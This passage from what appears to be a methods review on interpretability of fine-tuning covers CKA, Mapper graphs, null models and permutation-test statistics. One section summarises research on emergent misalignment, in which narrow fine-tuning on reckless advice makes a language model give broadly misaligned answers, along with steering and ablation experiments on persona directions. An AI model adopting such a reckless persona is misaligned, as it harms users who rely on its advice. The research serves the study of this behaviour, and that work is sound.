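Yavas and colleagues conclude that the best representations combine high isotropy with a balance between grouping similar meanings and spreading points out. Isotropy and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.63 across the ten sets of representations in the table, which gives some support for this. But RoBERTa after predictive training has the highest accuracy with an isotropy of just 0.70, and the accuracies span only four points. The table also favours contrastive and predictive training, because for those two methods it shows the training setting that scored best on this same task.

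A small effect on one test doesn't prove that a change is harmless. A finer measure of behaviour may still shift, as next-token probabilities did in the study by Malhotra and colleagues.

### Small changes with large effects

The opposite case, where a layer scores as almost unchanged but the change matters, is more worrying for an auditor. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the points vary most. Suppose the points have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the classifier uses only the second. If fine-tuning erased the second direction, CKA would still be 0.99995, although the classifier could no longer tell any two inputs apart.

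Emergent misalignment is a real example of a few directions having a large effect. It occurs when fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as reckless medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) asked whether this training builds something new or uses directions the model already has.

Nadaf looked for persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The difference in its representations of the answer therefore reflected only the description of the speaker. Repeating this across medicine, finance, sports and code gave four similar sets of directions, with an average overlap of 0.513, or 657 times what random directions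 would give. That ratio is limited evidence on its own, because directions for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. It is more useful to know that about 82% of the shared persona directions lay outside the shared style directions.

The interventions are stronger evidence:

- **Removing the directions during fine-tuning.** Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.
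- **Adding the directions to the original model.** Misaligned answers rose with the dose, from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.
- **Removing the directions after fine-tuning.** This eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, with a confidence interval of 17–52%.

The second result shows that the original model already had directions that could produce the behaviour, and the first suggests that fine-tuning normally uses them. But the original model had already been trained to follow instructions, and Nadaf acknowledges that the directions may have come from that training rather than from pretraining.

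Only 0.3% of the fine-tuning update lay along the persona directions, and subtracting that part afterwards did not reduce misalignment. A study that ranked directions by how far the weights had moved along them would probably have overlooked the persona directions.

### What an intervention adds, and what it leaves open

Unlike a geometric comparison, an intervention can rule out that a structure is only a by-product of training. Nadaf's removal experiment does this for broad misalignment, but its results still leave much open to interpretation.

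Removing the directions during training eliminated the narrow behaviour as well as the broad one. The rate of the bad advice the model was trained to give fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may have removed something specific to misalignment, or it may have left the model unable to play any bad character. The random control can't distinguish between these explanations, because a few random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of the model's activity, so removing them would rarely have any effect. Nadaf notes the lack of a control matched for activity. Removing other heavily used directions, such as those for style, would be a fairer comparison.

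A null result is also ambiguous. If two components can each produce the right answer on their own, removing either one changes nothing, and each looks unimportant until a researcher removes both. This could be why removing the persona directions after training had a limited effect, since the fine-tuned model may have developed other ways to produce the same behaviour. The intervention may also have been too weak.

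The outcome can even depend on the exact operation. Nadaf cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model by Drake and Eberstadt, who pushed the representations away from a persona direction during fine-tuning instead of removing the direction. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. They used one training run per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

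## What a study should show before reporting a topological shift

An intervention can test whether a structure affects behaviour, but a study must first show that the structure exists and that fine-tuning changed it. Two position papers propose standards of evidence for interpretability research. Most of their advice also applies to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, although the baselines have to change.

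### The case for stricter standards

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for matches that occur by chance.

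The paper collects similar failures in AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits (small sets of components that carry out a task) have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, even though these networks have learned nothing.

Its own experiments compare linear probes on a pretrained model with probes on 100 randomised copies. On sentences from film reviews, every layer of pretrained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks. A third test used probes on the model Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word vectors entering the first layer explained about 45% of the variance, and they still explained about 38% after passing through randomised layers. The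 trained model clearly beat that baseline only in its final layers.

A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn from the words themselves. Building the graphs of offensive tweets from a random network would show whether label-pure components require any training. It would not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the base model has already learned much that a random network lacks.

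The paper's remedy is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers compute probes, circuits and Mapper graphs from limited data, so each result needs a margin of error and a test against explicit alternatives.

More than one explanation may also fit the same results. In the paper's example, nodes A and B each copy a model's input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every answer, and so does a circuit with only B or with both. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle the question, because A and B tie. To find the right circuit, a researcher can set the input to 0 and force each node to 1 in turn. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts both results. Without that experiment, the researcher should conclude only that all three circuits fit. Similarly, the tweet graphs had very different numbers of components under different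 lenses, so a study should report the range of counts across lenses.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) criticises interpretability research for relying too much on intuition and attractive pictures. One of its examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after researchers randomised the model's weights, and the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People naturally notice edges, so the maps looked right even when they contained little information about the model.

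Leavitt and Morcos recommend claims that specific results could contradict, and they show how to strengthen a vague claim in stages. For fine-tuning, the stages might be:

- "Fine-tuning reorganises the model's internal space." This is too vague for any result to contradict it.
- "After fine-tuning, some components will be at least 90% pure." This could be false, but the base model may have such components too, and small ones can be pure by chance.
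- "If the model relies on separate regions, merging two of them will lower its accuracy." This predicts the result of an intervention.
- "Merging two regions will lower accuracy more than moving the same tweets equally far in random directions." This also tests a rival explanation, that any disturbance of that size does the same damage.

### Objections

Olah and Jermyn point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young sciences are often qualitative and become more quantitative as they mature. For example, biologists discovered cells decades before cancer researchers counted white blood cells. Demanding significance tests too early could discourage qualitative exploration.

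*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that only generates hypotheses, and Mapper is well suited to generating them. But using the same graph to suggest a hypothesis and to confirm it is a problem. Researchers could explore half of the 3,057 test tweets freely and test the resulting claim on the other half.

Stricter standards also require more computation. Shuffling labels needs no new training, however, and according to the paper, 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05 (1/21, or 0.048). Claims about training do require more training runs, but many of the models in these studies are small. Li and colleagues used about 14 GPU-hours for their whole study of four models and six datasets, so running everything five times would take about three days on one GPU. Malhotra and colleagues used a single Apple workstation. The extra computation is a more serious obstacle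 for large commercial models.

The objection that there is no neutral way to choose a null model is harder to answer. The sentiment probes, for example, looked impressive compared with guessing but unremarkable compared with random networks. The paper recommends that researchers report which null they used, but acknowledges that its framework can't stop them from defining the question in a way that favours their explanation. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise.

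Some nulls are also useless for particular measures. The paper lists random rotation as a null that takes little compute, but rotation doesn't change persistent homology. Every null score would therefore equal the real one, and the p-value would be 1 no matter how strong the structure was.

Changing the crosscoder's training objective removed most of its false latents, which gives some support to the view that better methods will fix these failures one by one. But Minder and colleagues knew the change had worked only because they checked both versions of the crosscoder against the models' own representations.

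### Ten steps

A study of fine-tuning could meet these standards by taking the following steps in order. Steps 3, 4, 5 and 7 are inferences from weaknesses in particular studies. The others follow published recommendations, although applying them to fine-tuning is partly an inference too.

1. State the claim and the result that would refute it.
2. Fix the settings in advance, or report the whole sweep.
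3. Use many lenses, most of them random directions.
4. Compare the same inputs in both models.
5. Report the points that the method discards.
6. Choose a null model that matches the claim.
7. Split the inputs into subgroups and give the chance level for each.
8. Repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds.
9. Add a simpler geometric measure.
10. Test whether the change affects behaviour.

### The claim and the settings

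*Position* (2026) says papers that make causal claims should say so in the abstract, list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly replace a claim that misses its threshold with a weaker one. For the tweets, researchers might predict that label purity will rise by at least 10 points more after training on real labels than after training on random ones, taking the median over 100 random lenses.

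Rair and colleagues chose their Mapper settings after inspecting the graphs. A follow-up study could apply the same settings to new tweets, or report the difference before and after fine-tuning for every combination of settings tested.

Making many comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. Six lenses, three levels of annotator agreement and three scores make 54 comparisons. If fine-tuning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 94% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 54, which gives about 0.0009. Reaching that threshold would take at least 1,079 null draws, so twenty are far too few. Naming one main comparison in advance removes the need for this correction.

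### Lenses, inputs and discarded points

A study should run both models on the same inputs, centre and rescale the activations, and use the same random directions for both. It can then also report which inputs moved from one component to another.

Discarded points can make a result much less certain than it looks. Suppose a method discards 20% of the tweets before fine-tuning and 27% after, close to the rates for the most disputed tweets under the centroid lens. Suppose also that 85% of the remaining tweets match their component's main label before fine-tuning and 95% after. The next table shows the overall match rate if none or all of the discarded tweets matched.

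| Model | Among the tweets kept | If no discarded tweet matched | If every discarded tweet matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned | 95% | 69% | 96% |

The ranges overlap almost completely. The extremes are unlikely, but they show that the ten-point rise depends on assumptions about the missing tweets.

### Nulls and subgroups

The null should remove the specific effect the study claims to have found. A study that makes a claim about what fine-tuning did should therefore compare it with random updates or training on random labels, since shuffling the labels of a finished graph is not enough.

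Shuffling labels within each subgroup gives that subgroup's chance level. The study should also test differences between subgroups directly. Suppose purity rises by 10 points for unanimous tweets and by 6 points for disputed ones, each with a standard error of 4. The first rise is 2.5 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.5, so only the first is significant at the usual threshold. But the difference between them is 4 points, with a standard error of 5.7 if the two estimates are independent, which is very weak evidence that fine-tuning affected the two groups differently.

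### Fifty lenses are one observation of training

Fifty lenses applied to the same trained model give fifty measurements of one training run, so they can't show how much another run would differ. If label purity rises under all fifty, the results can't be treated as fifty independent successes, which would happen by luck less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The 64 subsamples of each cloud in the persistent homology study have the same limitation.

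A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the rise in purity has a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs and 10 points between lenses. With R runs and L newly drawn lenses per run, the standard error of the average is

√(5²/R + 10²/(RL))

One run with 50 lenses has a standard error of 5.2 points, and adding lenses cannot bring it below 5. Five runs with ten lenses each need the same number of graphs but have a standard error of 2.6. Treating the 50 lenses as independent would wrongly give 1.4. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable single estimates can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

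The number of runs also limits how small the p-value of a permutation test can be. With three runs in each of two groups, there are only 20 ways to assign the runs to the groups, so the one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05.

With three objectives and three runs each, there are 9!/(3!)³ = 1,680 ways to assign the runs, from which Malhotra and colleagues calculate a minimum p-value of about 0.0006. But their statistic adds up the differences between all pairs of groups, so swapping the groups' names doesn't change it. The 1,680 assignments therefore include each distinct grouping six times. There are only 280 distinct groupings, so the minimum p-value is about 0.004. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, because their p-values were all above 0.9.

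Shuffling only among runs that share a seed leaves fewer groupings:

| Design | Distinct groupings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs on real labels, three on random labels | 20 | 0.05 |
| The same, in three pairs that each share a seed | 8 | 0.125 |
| Five pairs that each share a seed | 32 | 0.031 |
| Three objectives, three runs each | 280 | 0.004 |
| The same, with each seed used once per objective | 36 | 0.028 |

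The p-values for two groups are one-sided. Pairing raises the smallest possible p-value, but it removes variation between seeds, so with enough pairs it can make a real effect easier to detect.

### Simpler measures and behaviour

The ninth step, like the edge detector comparison, tests an elaborate tool against a simple one. If both give the same result, that result isn't evidence that the elaborate tool found anything extra. For the tweets, a simple measure would be the distance between the two class averages divided by the typical spread within each class, calculated in the full space for both models. If this ratio accounts for the rise in purity, the study can report that the classes moved apart and doesn't need a claim about topology.

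A linear classifier allows a clear test of the last step. It computes a score w·x + b, so moving points at right angles to w changes no prediction. A researcher could move two offensive regions of the final layer towards each other in such directions without changing any predictions. The separation in those directions would then be a by-product of training that doesn't affect the classifier's output. A claim that it matters would have to involve a non-linear classifier or an earlier layer.

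Removing a structure from a trained model shows only whether that model has come to depend on it. Leavitt and Morcos describe an earlier study in which they instead penalised networks during training for having neurons that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks largely did not need this selectivity, and some performed better with less of it. A fine-tuning study could penalise the separation between regions during training and check whether accuracy falls.

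Researchers should also confirm fast estimates with real interventions, as Li and colleagues did. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found that attribution patching estimates correlated negatively with the measured effects near the end of training.

### What the main studies checked

| Check | Rair and colleagues | Malhotra and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
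| Refutable claim | No clear threshold | No clear threshold | Predicted two faults, then tested for them | Clear question, no threshold |
| Settings | Chosen after inspection, partial sweep | Summary numbers from an earlier study | Range of cut-offs | 400 edges, after trying 100 to 700 |
| Several views | Six main lenses, two of them random | No lens needed, five layers | Two crosscoders and latent scaling | Three measures of change |
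| Same inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded data | Reported for each lens | Not applicable | Tested what the dictionary missed | Not applicable |
| Null or control | None for purity | Shuffled checkpoints, random cloud | Shared latents | Random edges, 20 draws |
| Subgroups | By agreement, no chance levels | By type of prompt | Early tokens and full responses | By task and dataset |
| New training runs | None reported for the graphs | Three seeds for three models, early steps only | None | None reported |
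| Simpler measure | Only after fine-tuning | Yes | Swap at the turn markers | CKA |
| Effect on behaviour | Not tested | Tracked, no intervention | Intervention | Intervention |

Some gaps in the table were unavoidable. Minder and colleagues couldn't repeat the original training because they compared models that other organisations had already released. But none of the four studies combined repeated fine-tuning with an intervention, so none can show that fine-tuning reliably produces a structure that the model then uses.

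### Matching the wording to the evidence

A study that compares one pair of models can report, in the past tense, what happened in those two models. A general claim in the present tense, such as "fine-tuning separates the classes", requires repeated runs and preferably several datasets. A study should use verbs such as "drives" and "governs" only if it intervened on the change itself. The next table applies these rules to the published wording.

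| Study | Published wording | Wording closer to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rair and colleagues | "fine-tuning restructures embedding space into modular, non-convex regions" | Components became purer under all six lenses, but their number depended on the lens |
| Malhotra and colleagues | "different alignment objectives induce distinguishable topological trajectories" | With one run per objective, the topological summaries differed by the end of training |
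| Li and colleagues | "effective fine-tuning is governed by a small, localised set of EAP-identified components" | The fine-tuned models relied on edges concentrated in a few layers, often not those whose attention changed most |
| Minder and colleagues | "BatchTopK crosscoders largely eliminate these artifacts" | No change needed for the chat models tested |

An auditor often needs to know only whether one particular model changed in a way that matters, not whether fine-tuning changes models in general. A study of a single pair of models can answer that if it compares the change with those caused by random updates of the same size and tests whether the change affects behaviour.
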